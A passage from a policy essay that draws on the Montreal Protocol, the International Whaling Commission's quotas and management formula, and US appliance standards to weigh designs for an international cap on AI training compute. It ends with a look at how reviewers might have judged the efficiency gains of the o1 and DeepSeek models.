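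Governments approved further exemptions that November. The American total for 2005 rose to 37% of 1991 consumption, according to the campaign group Pesticide Action Network's *U.S. Muscles Montreal Protocol on MB Limits* (2004). This exceeded the existing 30% limit, which was due to fall to zero in 2005. In April 2004, the British government had told Parliament that excessive exemptions should not phase the chemical "back in" (Hansard, 2004).

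The experts did recommend cuts. In TEAP's *Critical Use Nominations for Methyl Bromide* (2004), they assumed a standard dose per area of soil and the use of gas-tight plastic sheeting to stop leaks. Where alternatives existed and a government had no plan for adopting them, they typically recommended 10 to 20% less than the government had requested. Some governments objected in writing, and the committee changed its advice where it found technical errors or received new information. The table compares its advice for 2006 with the amounts in TEAP's *Evaluation of 2024 Critical Use Nominations for Methyl Bromide and Related Issues* (2024).

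| Methyl bromide for 2006 (tonnes) | Requested in 2004 | Recommended in October 2004 | Finally approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 9,379 | 6,886 | 8,082 |
| Israel | 1,082 | 880 | 880 |
| Australia | 81 | 66 | 75 |
| Canada | 54 | 45 | 54 |
| New Zealand | 53 | 42 | 42 |
| All applicants | 15,292 | 11,733 | 13,418 |

Israel and New Zealand received what the experts had recommended, while the United States received 17% more. Part of the difference may reflect later requests and evidence, since governments settled the 2006 amounts over three meetings. But the experts had left only 299 tonnes of the American request unassessed because they were unable to assess them, and approving all 299 tonnes would have brought the American total to only 7,185 tonnes.

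Governments were also supposed to approve new production only if stocks were insufficient. American companies held 12,994 tonnes in 2004, more than the country's entire exemption for 2005. TEAP notes that such stocks are private property and may not be available to the users who need them.

Developed countries' total exemptions fell from 16,050 tonnes in 2005 to 2,343 in 2011, and the United States received its last exemption for 2016. The only request for 2025 was 2.85 tonnes for a Canadian strawberry nursery. Governments must now approve any change to the expert committee's standard assumptions before it applies. This prevents arbitrary changes, but it also allows governments seeking exemptions to influence how their requests are judged.

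Exemptions from a compute cap would be more dangerous, because a government that obtained one for a single large "critical" training run, perhaps for drug research, could produce the kind of model the cap was meant to prevent.

### CFC-11 and undeclared production

The treaty relies on governments to report how much of each chemical their countries make and trade. Reports are due within nine months of the end of each year. From 2010, the timetable banned every country from making CFC-11 for ordinary uses, and reported production was close to zero.

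In May 2018, scientists led by Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration reported that the amount of CFC-11 in the air was falling only about half as fast as before 2012. Emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year, or 25%, and the most likely cause was new, undeclared production. A year later, researchers used measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan to trace 40 to 60% of the increase to eastern China, where factories had used the gas to make insulating foam. The Chinese government acted against illegal producers, and by 2019 global emissions had fallen back to roughly their earlier level.

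Independent measurement therefore revealed what official reports had not, but only after about six years, and partly because two stations happened to be downwind of the factories. IISD reports that governments were still discussing more regional monitoring in July 2026.

Violations of a compute treaty would be harder to detect. CFC-11 stays in the air for about 50 years and spreads around the world, so scientists can detect a violation long after it happens. A secret training run leaves no such trace. Inspectors would have to find the chips or the data centre, or wait until someone used the model. A six-year delay in detection would also be far too long.

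### Why governments could speed up the cuts

The evidence against CFCs became much stronger soon after the treaty was signed. British scientists had reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, and by 1988 research had firmly linked it to chlorine from CFCs. This made deeper cuts easier to justify, and four practical conditions made them achievable.

A small number of chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, so governments had few producers to control. Governments would have the same advantage in enforcing compute caps for now, since few companies can make advanced AI chips. But each cut to the cap would shrink that advantage. If the cap fell to 10²² FLOP, 16 H100 chips could reach it in about a week.

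Trade rules penalized countries that stayed outside the treaty. Members had to ban CFC imports from non-members starting in 1990 and exports to them starting in 1993, unless the non-member could show that it complied with the limits. A compute treaty could restrict chip sales in the same way. This would strongly pressure most countries to join, but it would put less pressure on the United States or China, because members depend on both for trade. Chip restrictions also wouldn't stop anyone from copying a finished model across a border as a file.

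Leading firms stood to gain from the phase-out. DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, announced in March 1988 that it would stop making them, and it was already developing replacements to sell. AI companies would have more mixed interests. A company with a very capable model could profit from a cap that stopped rivals from training a better one, if the treaty let it keep selling its own. But it would have little reason to want further cuts, which would also limit its new models.

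Finally, CFC users had substitutes. The treaty let them switch to hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which do less damage to ozone, and phased those out later. In 2007, after TEAP found that most HCFC uses had good alternatives, governments used the adjustment procedure to bring developing countries' HCFC phase-out forward from 2040 to 2030. Rich countries also paid poorer ones the agreed extra cost of switching. In the first year of one such project, in Argentina, organisers trained about 3,000 farmers to use alternatives to methyl bromide.

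This is the condition that compute caps most clearly lack. A refrigerator with a different gas still keeps food cold, but a compute cap is meant to limit the same general capability that makes a large model valuable. Specialised models could replace general ones for some uses, such as predicting protein shapes, and developers could keep improving products built on existing models. But customers who wanted a more capable general model would have to go without, and each cut to the cap would give them and their suppliers another reason to oppose the next.

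## The International Whaling Commission: scientific advice and deadlock

The International Whaling Commission (IWC) sets catch limits for whales. Unlike members of the Montreal Protocol, its members can opt out of a cut, and a minority of them can block any change to a limit. In the 1950s and 1960s, these rules let whaling countries keep catches above what whale stocks could sustain. Since 1986, the minority's power to block changes has kept the limit for commercial whaling at zero, even though the Commission has accepted a scientific formula for setting safe catches.

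The *1946 Whaling Convention* gives each member government one vote. Most decisions need a simple majority, but changing a catch limit needs three-quarters of the votes cast. Governments then have ninety days to object. A government that objects is exempt from the change, and its objection gives the others more time to object.

In 1964 the Commission voted to close the last Antarctic waters where whalers could still hunt blue whales. Japan and Norway objected, and the United Kingdom and the Soviet Union did so later, according to a notice reprinted by the Marine Mammal Commission. Their objections exempted them from the ban, though they were the countries most likely to break it. If a compute treaty also let members opt out by objecting, the United States or China could exempt itself from every cut.

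### Quotas above the scientific advice

The Antarctic quota was set in blue whale units, each equal to one blue whale, two fin whales or six of the smaller sei whales. Whalers preferred blue whales because they were the largest, and the quota let them take as many as they could find. They caught nearly 30,000 blue whales in one season in the 1930s, but barely a hundred a season by the mid-1960s.

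John Gulland, a British fisheries scientist who advised the Commission, explains in *The Plight of the Whales* how a small error in the quota grew. After 1950 whalers caught mostly fin whales, and the quota was at first perhaps only 10% higher than the stock could sustain. As the stock shrank, the sustainable catch fell but the quota stayed the same, so the gap between them widened. An unchanged compute cap similarly moves further above the safe level over time.

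The whaling countries at first refused cuts, arguing that the evidence was too weak. The Commission then appointed a committee of three scientists, later four, including Gulland. They predicted the next season's fin whale catch to within 150 animals. The catch was 13,853, down from about 25,000 a year up to 1962. When the Commission met in 1964, hardly anyone disputed the science. Japan, the Netherlands, Norway and the Soviet Union still rejected a large cut, now because their whaling industries could not afford one. Every other member voted for it, but four votes were enough to block it.

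| Antarctic season | Quota (blue whale units) | How governments set it |
|---|---|---|
| 1962/63 | 15,000 | Existing quota, due to continue until changed |
| 1963/64 | 10,000 | Commission decision, for one season |
| 1964/65 | 8,000 | Chosen by the four whaling countries after the Commission failed to agree |
| 1965/66 | 4,500 | Commission compromise; scientists had advised at most 2,500 |

The quotas for 1962/63 and 1963/64 come from an amendment reprinted by the Marine Mammal Commission, and the 1964/65 figure comes from the Bureau of International Whaling Statistics' *International Whaling Statistics No. LVI* (1965). The quota fell by 70% in three years, but whale numbers fell faster. In 1964/65 whalers caught more than twice what the stocks could sustain, according to *The New Whaling Agreements*, a 1965 note in the journal *Oryx*. They did so partly by killing about 20,000 sei whales,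 a third of the Antarctic stock.

Better evidence removed one excuse for delay but did not change the vote. Precise measurements of training efficiency might likewise fail to lower a compute cap if the countries with the largest AI industries held vetoes. Gulland wanted the United Nations to own the whales, borrow money to compensate whaling companies, and repay the loan from larger catches once the stocks recovered. A compute cap creates no similar future revenue for compensating developers.

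### The moratorium and its missing deadline

In 1982 the Commission voted to set all commercial catch limits to zero from the 1985/86 season. The proposal passed with 25 votes in favour, one more than it needed, with 7 against and 5 abstentions. According to the International Whaling Commission's *The 'moratorium'*, members disagreed about whether whaling was acceptable at all, and scientists lacked the data to apply the existing method of setting limits.

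In the text, reprinted in *Amendments to the Schedule of the International Convention*, the International Whaling Commission promised a comprehensive assessment "by 1990 at the latest", after which it would consider other catch limits. But it had no duty to adopt any, and the zero catch limit had no expiry date, so whaling remained banned if members could not agree. *Amendments to the Schedule of the International Convention* (1998) records, for example, that members left the ban unchanged that year and only put new dates on the tables of catch limits.

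Morishita and Goodman (2011) argue in *The IWC moratorium on commercial whaling was not a value judgment* that the Commission never intended a permanent ban. Their reading of the text is fair, but the intention made little difference. In 2005 a Japanese proposal to lift the moratorium failed by 29 votes to 23. A year later members voted 33 to 32 for a resolution calling the ban "no longer necessary" (*Another close call whaling moratorium*), but it had no legal effect because the vote fell far short of the required three-quarters majority.

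Opponents of whaling cannot get a three-quarters majority for their own proposals either. In 2018 the Commission rejected both new catch limits and a whale sanctuary in the South Atlantic, according to the International Whaling Commission's *Amendments To The Schedule To The International Convention*. The sanctuary failed again in October 2026 at a meeting in Hobart, Australia, as Rhein-Zeitung's *«Bittere Bilanz» in Hobart* (2026) reports. A resolution that could have led back to commercial whaling was withdrawn on the last day of the same meeting (Kessler (2026), *International Whaling Commission rejects push to revive commercial whaling*). If all 89 current members voted, setting a limit above zero would take 67 votes, so 23 members could block it.

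When governments disagreed, the default therefore decided whether whaling continued. It continued before the moratorium and has stayed banned since. If a compute treaty requires a large majority for every change, its drafters largely determine the long-term cap when they choose what happens if governments can't reach that majority.

### Success or warning?

Many supporters of the moratorium don't see this as a failure. In *IWC70*, the campaign group OceanCare welcomed the ban's survival at Hobart. Some 50,000 humpback whales now migrate to Antarctic feeding grounds, according to The Queenslander's *‘Not all good news’ amid whale conservation anniversary* (2026). The moratorium isn't the only cause, because the Commission had banned humpback hunting in several oceans by the mid-1960s. But it greatly reduced whaling despite large loopholes. Norway and Iceland hunted under objections, and Japan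 issued permits for "scientific" whaling. *Another close call whaling moratorium* puts the total killed from 1985 to 2006 at more than 24,000, not many more than the number of sei whales killed in the 1964/65 season.

Japan's departure is the main evidence on the other side. Japan announced in December 2018 that it would leave the Commission, and it resumed commercial whaling in its own waters in July 2019. The government complained that the Commission had broken its promise to review the ban by 1990, according to the Tokyo Foundation for Policy Research. Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2018) also stressed that the treaty's aims include the orderly development of whaling as well as conservation.

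Japan's departure did less damage than it might have, because Japan stopped whaling in the Antarctic and its catch limits for 2026 total 437 whales, according to the Fisheries Agency of Japan's *Initial allocations of TAC for 2026*. A government that left a compute treaty might not limit itself so strictly, and one large training run could do far more harm than catching a few hundred whales. A strict default therefore needs some way to respond to evidence, or the governments it frustrates may leave.

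### A formula tested before use

From 1975 the Commission set catch limits using a procedure that needed facts about whale stocks that nobody could measure well. *International Management of Whales and Whaling* (Gambell, 1993), by the Commission's secretary, describes the procedure's history. After the moratorium, the Commission's scientists spent about eight years developing a replacement, the Revised Management Procedure. It offers a third option besides a fixed timetable and expert judgement. Governments agree on a formula, scientists supply the data, and the formula gives the catch limit.

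The formula needs only the record of past catches and estimates of whale numbers from surveys at sea, with their margins of error. Aldrin, Huseby and Schweder (2006), in *Simulation trials for a re-tuned Catch Limit Algorithm*, set out the calculation. It starts from a simple model of the stock:

*P*ₜ₊₁ = *P*ₜ − *C*ₜ + 1.4184 × *μ* × *P*ₜ × (1 − (*P*ₜ/*P*₀)²)

Here *P*ₜ is the number of whales in year *t*, *C*ₜ is the catch, *P*₀ is the number before whaling began and *μ* measures how fast the stock can grow. If scientists knew all these values, the catch limit *L* would be

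*L* = 3 × *μ* × (*D* − 0.54) × *P*

where *P* is the current stock and *D* is its size as a share of *P*₀. If *D* is 0.54 or less, the limit is zero. For a stock of 20,000 whales at 80% of its original size, with *μ* at 0.02, the limit is 312.

Since scientists don't know the true values of *μ*, *D* and survey bias, a computer program calculates *L* for many combinations of them and gives more weight to those that fit the surveys. It then takes a chosen percentile of the results, about the 40th in the most cautious version that Aldrin and colleagues tested. The program also treats the surveys' margins of error as four times larger than reported, so that one unusual survey cannot move the limit much.

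This design puts the burden of proof on whalers, because a country that wants a quota has to pay for surveys. With no survey, the program treats every value of *D* from 0 to 1 as equally likely. The limit then has a 54% chance of being zero, so its 40th percentile is also zero.

The scientists tested the formula on simulated whale populations, where they knew the true numbers. In each simulated year, the computer produced imperfect survey data, applied the formula, removed the permitted catch and let the population grow. Aldrin and colleagues ran 33 such scenarios, each 100 or 400 times. Their scenarios included:

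- surveys that overestimated whale numbers by 50%;
- records that showed only half of the past catch;
- disasters that halved the population every fifty years on average;
- an environment that gradually came to support only half as many whales.

The International Whaling Commission's *Resolution on the Revised Management Scheme* (1994) notes that the Soviet Union had substantially under-reported its catches, including those of blue whales.

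Governments could choose how cautious the formula should be. The three standard settings were meant to leave a typical stock at 60, 66 or 72% of its natural level after a century. When Aldrin and colleagues extended the simulations to 300 years, the stock ended up at 73, 74 and 76%. The choice of setting therefore mattered much less in the long run than it had appeared to in the shorter tests.

### Accepted in 1994, never used by the Commission

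The Commission accepted the formula in 1994 and barred any adjustment to it without the Commission's instructions. But the same resolution postponed the formula's use until members had added an inspection system and other rules to the treaty's Schedule, a change that again needed a three-quarters majority. Even then, the Commission would have had to approve each limit the formula produced.

Members negotiated over those rules for twelve years, until a working group declared an impasse in 2006. They disagreed about observers on ships, DNA records of whale meat, animal welfare, who should pay, and whether agreement on the rules should end the moratorium. Some of these demands were reasonable, especially given the Soviet fraud, but governments that opposed all whaling could also use them to block the formula without disputing the science.

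Norway and Japan use the formula to set their own catch limits. A recalculation in 2024 raised Japan's limit for sei whales from 25 to 56 and cut its limit for Bryde's whales from 187 to 154, according to the Fisheries Agency of Japan's *Japan’s continued cooperation with the IWC after its withdrawal from the ICRW*. International scientists reviewed the calculations.

Whoever chooses the settings and scenarios can still influence the result. *Catch limits for western North Pacific sei, Bryde's and common minke whales*, by Japan's RMP Team, shows that Japan, like Norway, uses the 60% setting, the least cautious of the three. Japanese scientists also left out some hypotheses about how whale stocks mix because they judged them too speculative.

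### A tested formula for a compute cap

The equivalent for AI would set the cap at the target for effective compute divided by a chosen percentile of estimated training efficiency. Most of the whaling formula's parts have a counterpart:

| Whaling formula | Compute cap |
|---|---|
| Record of past catches | FLOP and test scores of every monitored training run |
| Surveys of whale numbers, with margins of error | Reference experiments on efficiency near the cap, with margins of error |
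| Plausible range for a stock's growth | Plausible range for yearly efficiency gains, such as 1.5 to 60 times |
| Stock level below which the catch is zero | Level of effective compute above which new runs stop |
| New calculation at least every six years | New calculation every few months |

If inspectors received no new data, the range of possible efficiency would widen, and a formula that used a high percentile of that range would lower the cap. This would give developers a reason to cooperate with measurement.

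Before signing, the parties could test the formula on simulated AI industries. In some simulations, developers might hide half their efficiency gains, test questions might leak, or a new architecture might appear between two measurements. The parties could then compare how often each version of the formula allowed more than twice the target, and how much lawful AI training it needlessly blocked.

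The Taylor-style formula described earlier can illustrate such tests. In it, *φ* is the share of a measured excess that the next cut corrects. Suppose the forecast of efficiency growth is right but measurements of the excess are randomly wrong, typically by a factor of two. With *φ* = 1, the cap is also typically off by a factor of two. With *φ* = 0.5, it is typically off by a factor of about 1.5, because errors from different reviews partly cancel. But if developers always hide half their efficiency, the cap settles at twice the target with either value. A lower *φ* therefore reduces the effect of random error but not of concealment, which calls for better inspection or a safety margin.

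Simulations would be less reliable for AI than for whales. Even the most productive stock in the whaling formula's model grows by only about 7% a year, and biologists know roughly how populations behave. Nobody knows how large AI efficiency gains could be, and the testers may not imagine the most dangerous scenario. *Some lessons from implementing management procedures*, which draws on experience in fisheries, compares a formula to an autopilot but recommends scheduled reviews and a way to intervene.

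Fisheries regulators have also turned to formulas because yearly negotiations went badly. A 2022 draft from ICCAT, the Atlantic tuna commission, proposed a formula for bluefin tuna and noted that members had often struggled to agree on catches. For a compute cap, the parties would need to bring both the formula and its inspection system into force on the treaty's first day. Each cap the formula produces should then take effect without a vote, since requiring approval would bring back the veto that kept whaling quotas too high in 1964.

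## A scheduled decline that experts may only speed up

A treaty can combine a fixed schedule with expert review by setting a yearly cut to the compute cap in its text and letting a review body lower the cap further but never raise it. If the experts can't agree, the cap still falls at the scheduled rate. Under the whaling convention, deadlock left the old catch limit in place. None of the draft AI treaties uses this design, so the terms below are only illustrations.

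### Terms the treaty would have to fix

| Term | Possible choice | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Default rate | Divide the cap by 3 each year | Too slow if efficiency surges, too strict if it stalls |
| Largest single cut | Tenfold, on top of the default | A bigger jump in efficiency would need several cuts |
| Vote | Nine of fifteen experts | Governments may not accept a cut they can't veto |
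| Duration | One year, or permanent | A temporary cut may lapse too soon, and a mistaken permanent one never does |
| Appeal | A separate panel rules within 60 days on errors of measurement or procedure; the cut applies meanwhile | Developers may appeal against every cut |
| Reversal | Three-quarters of governments, including the United States and China | Either country could keep a mistaken cut in force |

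With yearly reviews, the default cut and an extra tenfold cut would together offset thirtyfold growth in efficiency. That would be enough for most published estimates of efficiency growth, but not the highest.

The treaty would also need a rule for training runs already under way. Developers could lose months of work if every cut stopped these runs, but if they were always allowed to finish, they would rush to start large runs before each review. A compromise would let them finish any run that inspectors approved before the experts announced they were considering a cut.

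Exceptions need as much care as the cap itself. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, the Technical Body may let developers exceed 10²⁴ FLOP for safety tests, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other work that its Director-General considers safe, unless the United States or China vetoes the exception. If a treaty allowed experts only to speed up the cap's decline but made exceptions this easy to get, the experts could still loosen the limit by granting them.

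### Davidad's rising thresholds

The closest published design gives experts a similar power to cut the cap, but its schedule raises the cap over time. David Dalrymple, an AI safety researcher known as davidad, posted it on the forum LessWrong in July 2023. The AI Alignment Forum's index of posts on *Compute Governance* lists it as proposed rules against "lab leak" accidents during training.

Dalrymple proposes two compute thresholds for AI training runs. Inspectors must oversee any run above the "Frontier" threshold, and runs above the higher "Horizon" threshold are forbidden by default. Both thresholds rise slightly every day, so that the end of a pause on AI development doesn't bring a sudden jump in capability. When a discovery makes training more efficient, a neutral international board of experts can lower both by a rapid but formal vote.

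A run above the Horizon threshold may go ahead only if a supermajority of the board finds the run's safety mechanisms adequate and the representatives of all the parties agree. A single government can therefore block an exception, but Dalrymple gives governments no veto over cuts. A treaty that lets experts only speed up a scheduled decline could copy that arrangement.

Dalrymple doesn't specify how fast the cap would rise each day or what majority could cut it. A rise of 0.1% a day would compound to 44% a year. If training efficiency also tripled every year and the board never agreed on a cut, the effective compute allowed would grow about 350-fold in four years. Dalrymple's design relies on the board to keep voting for cuts, whereas a falling schedule offers some protection even if the experts never act.

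A treaty could still avoid a sudden jump without letting the FLOP cap rise. If efficiency tripled each year and the schedule divided the cap by 2.1 instead of 3, developers would get about 43% more effective compute every year.

In *Priorities for the UK Foundation Models Taskforce* (2023), the AI company Conjecture recommended the same two thresholds to the British government. Under its proposal, regulators could lower both thresholds to account for better algorithms, or relax the ban given enough evidence and credible plans for controlling the models. The proposal set no schedule for either change.

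### The case for one-way power

The experts have no power to grant developers a higher cap. Developers therefore have less reason to build data centres in the hope of a generous review, as Kydland and Prescott's theory predicts they would if the experts could raise the cap. Neither the United States nor China needs to worry that the experts will loosen the cap to suit the other.

American energy standards for appliances already work this way. The Department of Energy regulates more than 60 categories of appliances and equipment, and must normally review each standard every six years. At each review, it can only keep the standard or tighten it. Under the law, as quoted in Legal Planet's *No, DOE, You Can’t Roll Back Product Efficiency Standards* (2025), the Secretary of Energy "may not prescribe any amended standard which increases the maximum allowable energy use".

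The department has often missed its deadlines. In 2021 it had 33 overdue rulemakings, equal to about half of all its standards, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reforming the Energy Policy and Conservation Act* (2026). While a review is late, the old standard stays in force, because the law does not tighten it automatically. A compute treaty with a default rate would do better here, since the scheduled cut would take effect even if the experts had not finished.

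### Mistakes accumulate in one direction

In an ordinary review, experts can correct last year's measurement error when they measure again. If they may only speed up the decline, they can lower a cap that is too loose but can't raise one that is too strict, so the cap continues to reflect their largest overestimate of efficiency.

Suppose efficiency really does triple every year, so that the default cut is exactly right. The experts' measurements are randomly too high or too low, with a standard deviation of a factor of two. When they measure too low, they do nothing. When they measure too high, they see an excess that isn't there and cut the cap. After *n* reviews, the effective compute allowed, relative to the target, is

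*X* = min(1, 1/*ε*₁, 1/*ε*₂, …, 1/*ε*ₙ)

where each *ε* is the measured excess divided by the true one. If the errors are independent, the median result after four yearly reviews is half the target. With sixteen quarterly reviews over the same four years, it is about 30%. Meeting more often helps an ordinary review keep up with efficiency, but here it gives the experts more chances to cut by mistake.

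A twofold margin modelled on the EU's carbon reserve would reduce this problem. The median cap would equal the target after four yearly reviews and be about 60% of it after sixteen quarterly reviews. However, the reviews would not correct a real excess of up to twofold.

One estimate suggests that ignoring small corrections to appliance standards would have made little difference. The Congressional Research Service calculated that requiring a minimum energy saving for new standards would have stopped 14 of the 26 rulemakings from 2013 to 2017, but those 14 accounted for only 8% of the energy saved. Small excesses in a compute cap can add up from year to year, though, so the experts should measure the total excess since the treaty began.

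### A four-year example

Suppose the cap starts at 10²⁴ FLOP and falls by a factor of 3 at the end of each year. Efficiency doubles in each of the first two years, then grows tenfold in each of the next two. At the first review, leaked test questions make models look far more capable than they are, so the experts cut the cap by an extra factor of 10. After that, they measure accurately and remove any excess over the target.

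The table shows the effective compute allowed just after each yearly reset, as a multiple of the target. The last column assumes the experts deadlock in the fourth year.

| Design | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 4 with deadlock |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule alone | 0.67 | 0.44 | 1.5 | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| Permanent cuts | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Cuts that lapse after a year | 0.07 | 0.44 | 1 | 1 | 4.9 |
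| Permanent cuts; governments reverse the mistake in year 2 | 0.07 | 0.44 | 1 | 1 | 3.3 |
| Cuts brought forward from the schedule | 0.07 | 0.13 | 1 | 1 | 4.9 |

If cuts are permanent, the mistake limits developers to about 4% of the target in the second year. The later surge in efficiency happens to offset most of the error, but if efficiency had kept doubling, developers would have ended the four years with 2% of the target. The mistake also lowers the cap to 3.7 × 10²¹ FLOP in the third year, when the correct cap would still be 2.5 × 10²². The mistaken cap is below the 10²² FLOP at which monitoring begins in MIRI's draft.

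If cuts are temporary, a mistaken one expires after a year with no vote needed. But a real gain in efficiency doesn't disappear when the cut expires, so the experts must keep renewing every justified cut. If they don't renew them in the fourth year, developers get almost five times the target. Each renewal also gives lobbyists a chance to loosen the cap, which the one-way design was supposed to prevent.

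Letting governments reverse a cut avoids yearly renewals, and a high voting threshold makes reversal hard to abuse. But reversal may fail when it is needed, because a government whose companies lag behind might prefer to keep a mistaken cut that holds back its rivals. The cut would then stay in place, just as it would if cuts were permanent. Aguirre's *Appendixes* likewise prohibit the most powerful models until there is an international agreement to lift the cap.

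In the last row, experts make an extra cut by bringing future scheduled reductions forward, and the cap then stays where it is until the schedule catches up. At a default rate of threefold a year, the schedule takes a little over two years to catch up with a tenfold cut. The effect of a mistaken cut gradually disappears this way, so the experts don't need the power to raise the cap. Adjustments to the ozone treaty often worked like this, bringing forward cuts that governments had already planned.

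But the cap would also stand still after a cut that was right. If efficiency really had jumped tenfold and then tripled each year, the cap would be ten times too loose by the time the schedule caught up, unless the experts kept cutting. The treaty could therefore count each cut as an advance on the schedule until a separate team repeated the measurement. If that team confirmed the jump, the cut would lower the whole remaining schedule. This looks better than making every cut temporary or every cut permanent, but it depends on the second team not sharing the first team's errors, as it would if both used the same leaked test.

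### Experts may hesitate

Economists have long argued that people who expect to learn more should avoid decisions they can't undo. *Preferences Yielding the "Precautionary Effect"* (2009) traces this "irreversibility effect" to 1974 work on the environment. An expert who expects better data in six months has a reason to delay a permanent cut. But training a dangerous model is also irreversible, which is a reason to cut now and study the data later. If the experts' cuts can fade over time, the experts can give more weight to the danger of training such a model.

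Voters can also reject a cut they all want today because the decision may last. *Dynamic Collective Choice with Endogenous Status Quo* (Dziuda and Loeper, 2010) models two players who repeatedly choose between two policies as conditions change. A change needs both votes, and the policy in force becomes the default for the next round. Players therefore vote partly to secure a good default, even when another policy would suit them better now. In the published version, Dziuda and Loeper (2016) find that sufficiently patient players may never agree to a change, even if their preferences are very similar.

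A voter who opposes a permanent cut may support a temporary one. Suppose a cut is worth 1 to the voter this year and is equally likely to bring a benefit of 1 or a loss of 4 next year. A permanent cut has an expected value of 1 + 0.5 − 2 = −0.5, so the voter opposes it. A one-year cut that the voter could renew if it was still useful has an expected value of 1 + 0.5 = 1.5.

Dziuda and Loeper find that automatic expiry usually improves the outcome, and that requiring fewer votes for a change also helps. The players in their model can agree to reverse a change later, so voters would presumably be even more reluctant to approve a cut that could never be reversed. Both points favour requiring nine votes out of fifteen rather than twelve, and making cuts provisional rather than permanent.

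### Bargaining over the default rate

Governments that know the experts can never raise the cap will probably demand a slower schedule before they sign. Suppose they agree to divide the cap by 1.5 each year instead of 3. If efficiency triples every year and the experts deadlock throughout, the cap will be 16 times too high after four years. Dividing by 3 would have offset the efficiency gains.

There is also a good argument for a slower schedule. If efficiency only doubles each year, four years of threefold annual cuts leave developers with a fifth of the target. The experts can't correct this, but they can speed up a schedule that is too slow. Someone who expects the review to work well should therefore choose a default rate near the bottom of the plausible range, and someone who expects deadlock should choose a faster one.

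The treaty could also make the scheduled cut larger when the experts miss their deadline. For example, the cap could halve in a year when they published an estimate on time and fall to a quarter when they didn't. Developers would then want the review to finish on time. Anyone who wanted a stricter cap might try to delay it, so the treaty would have to let a majority of the experts publish without the others' consent.

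### Lobbying moves to blocking cuts

Under the nine-vote rule, seven of the fifteen experts can block an extra cut, so opponents need fewer allies than they would need to win an increase in an ordinary review. If efficiency grew threefold a year, blocking an extra cut would gain them nothing beyond the default. If it grew tenfold, a year's delay would make the cap 3.3 times looser. Opponents would therefore gain more from lobbying when efficiency grew faster, which is also when the extra cuts would matter most.

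Opponents of American appliance standards have also looked for ways around the one-way rule. In 2025 Congress and the President revoked three recent tightenings by law. That May the Department of Energy announced 24 actions to change efficiency standards. According to the Congressional Research Service, one of the department's arguments was that the one-way rule protects only the levels that Congress wrote into law, which would let the department undo its own earlier cuts. In February 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would allow the department to revoke standards and would end the reviews held every six years. The bill then went to a Senate committee.

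The courts have become another route. An appeals court had upheld the department's 2023 standards for household furnaces and commercial water heaters. According to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026), the Supreme Court set that ruling aside in June 2026 and told the appeals court to reconsider it in light of the government's changed position.

The one-way rule has still made standards harder to weaken, since opponents have had to seek new laws or contest what the rule means. A compute treaty should state that the ban on increases protects the experts' own cuts as well as the original schedule, and that a change of government doesn't reopen them. It should apply the same ban to the rules for counting FLOP. Otherwise a government that couldn't raise the cap could push for a definition of training that excluded part of the computation.

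## How each design copes with a sudden efficiency gain

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, the first "reasoning" model, which works through a problem in writing before it answers. The Chinese company DeepSeek released V3, an unusually cheap model, that December, and R1, a reasoning model that roughly matched o1, in January 2025. Nvidia's shares then fell by about 17% amid speculation that AI developers would need far fewer chips. A body in charge of a compute cap would have had to decide whether training had suddenly become more efficient, and by how much.

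### What was new and what was only cheap

OpenAI gave o1 an extra stage of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training strengthens the reasoning that led to correct answers. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimates that this stage probably added less than 20% to the training compute. Without it, o1's likely predecessor GPT-4o would have needed about nine times as much pre-training compute to match o1 on a test of PhD-level science questions. Across several tests and models, the central estimate of this multiple was around 10, with a range from 1 to 100, though creative writing barely improved.

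DeepSeek used about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train V3. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* infers that the first round of reinforcement learning for R1 took another 6 × 10²³ FLOP, though the figure could easily be half that. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) puts R1's total at 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and gives a speculative estimate of 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP for o1.

DeepSeek's V3 performed as well as Meta's Llama 3 405B with about a tenth of the compute, but Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress likely spurs more spending on compute not less* calls the improvement "not highly unusual". Dario Amodei's *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* goes further, calling V3 "on-trend at best". Amodei runs Anthropic, a competitor, and was arguing for tighter export controls, but Epoch AI had no such stake.

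The disagreement depends on which model one compares with V3. Meta had released Llama 3 405B five months earlier, and even a tenfold annual gain in efficiency would explain only a 2.6-fold saving in that time. Amodei instead compared V3 with American models developed about a year earlier. If costs fall fourfold a year and V3 was about a factor of two weaker than those models, an eightfold saving is normal. So V3 was well ahead of Meta's methods but not of Anthropic's private ones. A cap has to follow the most efficient developer, so reasoning training was the larger jump for a review body.

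### What outsiders could have concluded

A month after o1-preview came out, outsiders could see much higher scores in maths and science. But OpenAI hid the model's reasoning and did not disclose its training compute, so nobody outside could tell whether the gains came from a better method or a larger training run. A careful review body would have opened an investigation and left the cap unchanged.

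After six months, DeepSeek had published its method, and other companies had built reasoning models too. The body could have concluded that the gain was real and easy to copy, but it would still have had no reliable figure for how much to lower the cap. According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, researchers at OpenAI reportedly suspected that DeepSeek had trained R1 on outputs from OpenAI's models. If so, part of DeepSeek's saving would have come from compute that OpenAI had already used.

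Epoch AI published its estimate of a tenfold efficiency gain in August 2025, eleven months after o1-preview's release. The estimate's range of 1 to 100 would have supported anything from no cut to a hundredfold cut. Overall trends were not much clearer. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90% acceleration in the best capability scores to April 2024, five months before o1-preview. In April 2026, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* reported strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures.

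When Epoch AI compared o1 with the model OpenAI had built it from, it had to guess which model that was and how much compute each had taken. Treaty inspectors with exact FLOP counts and access to both models could have made the comparison much faster, within weeks.

### Larger gains, revealed late

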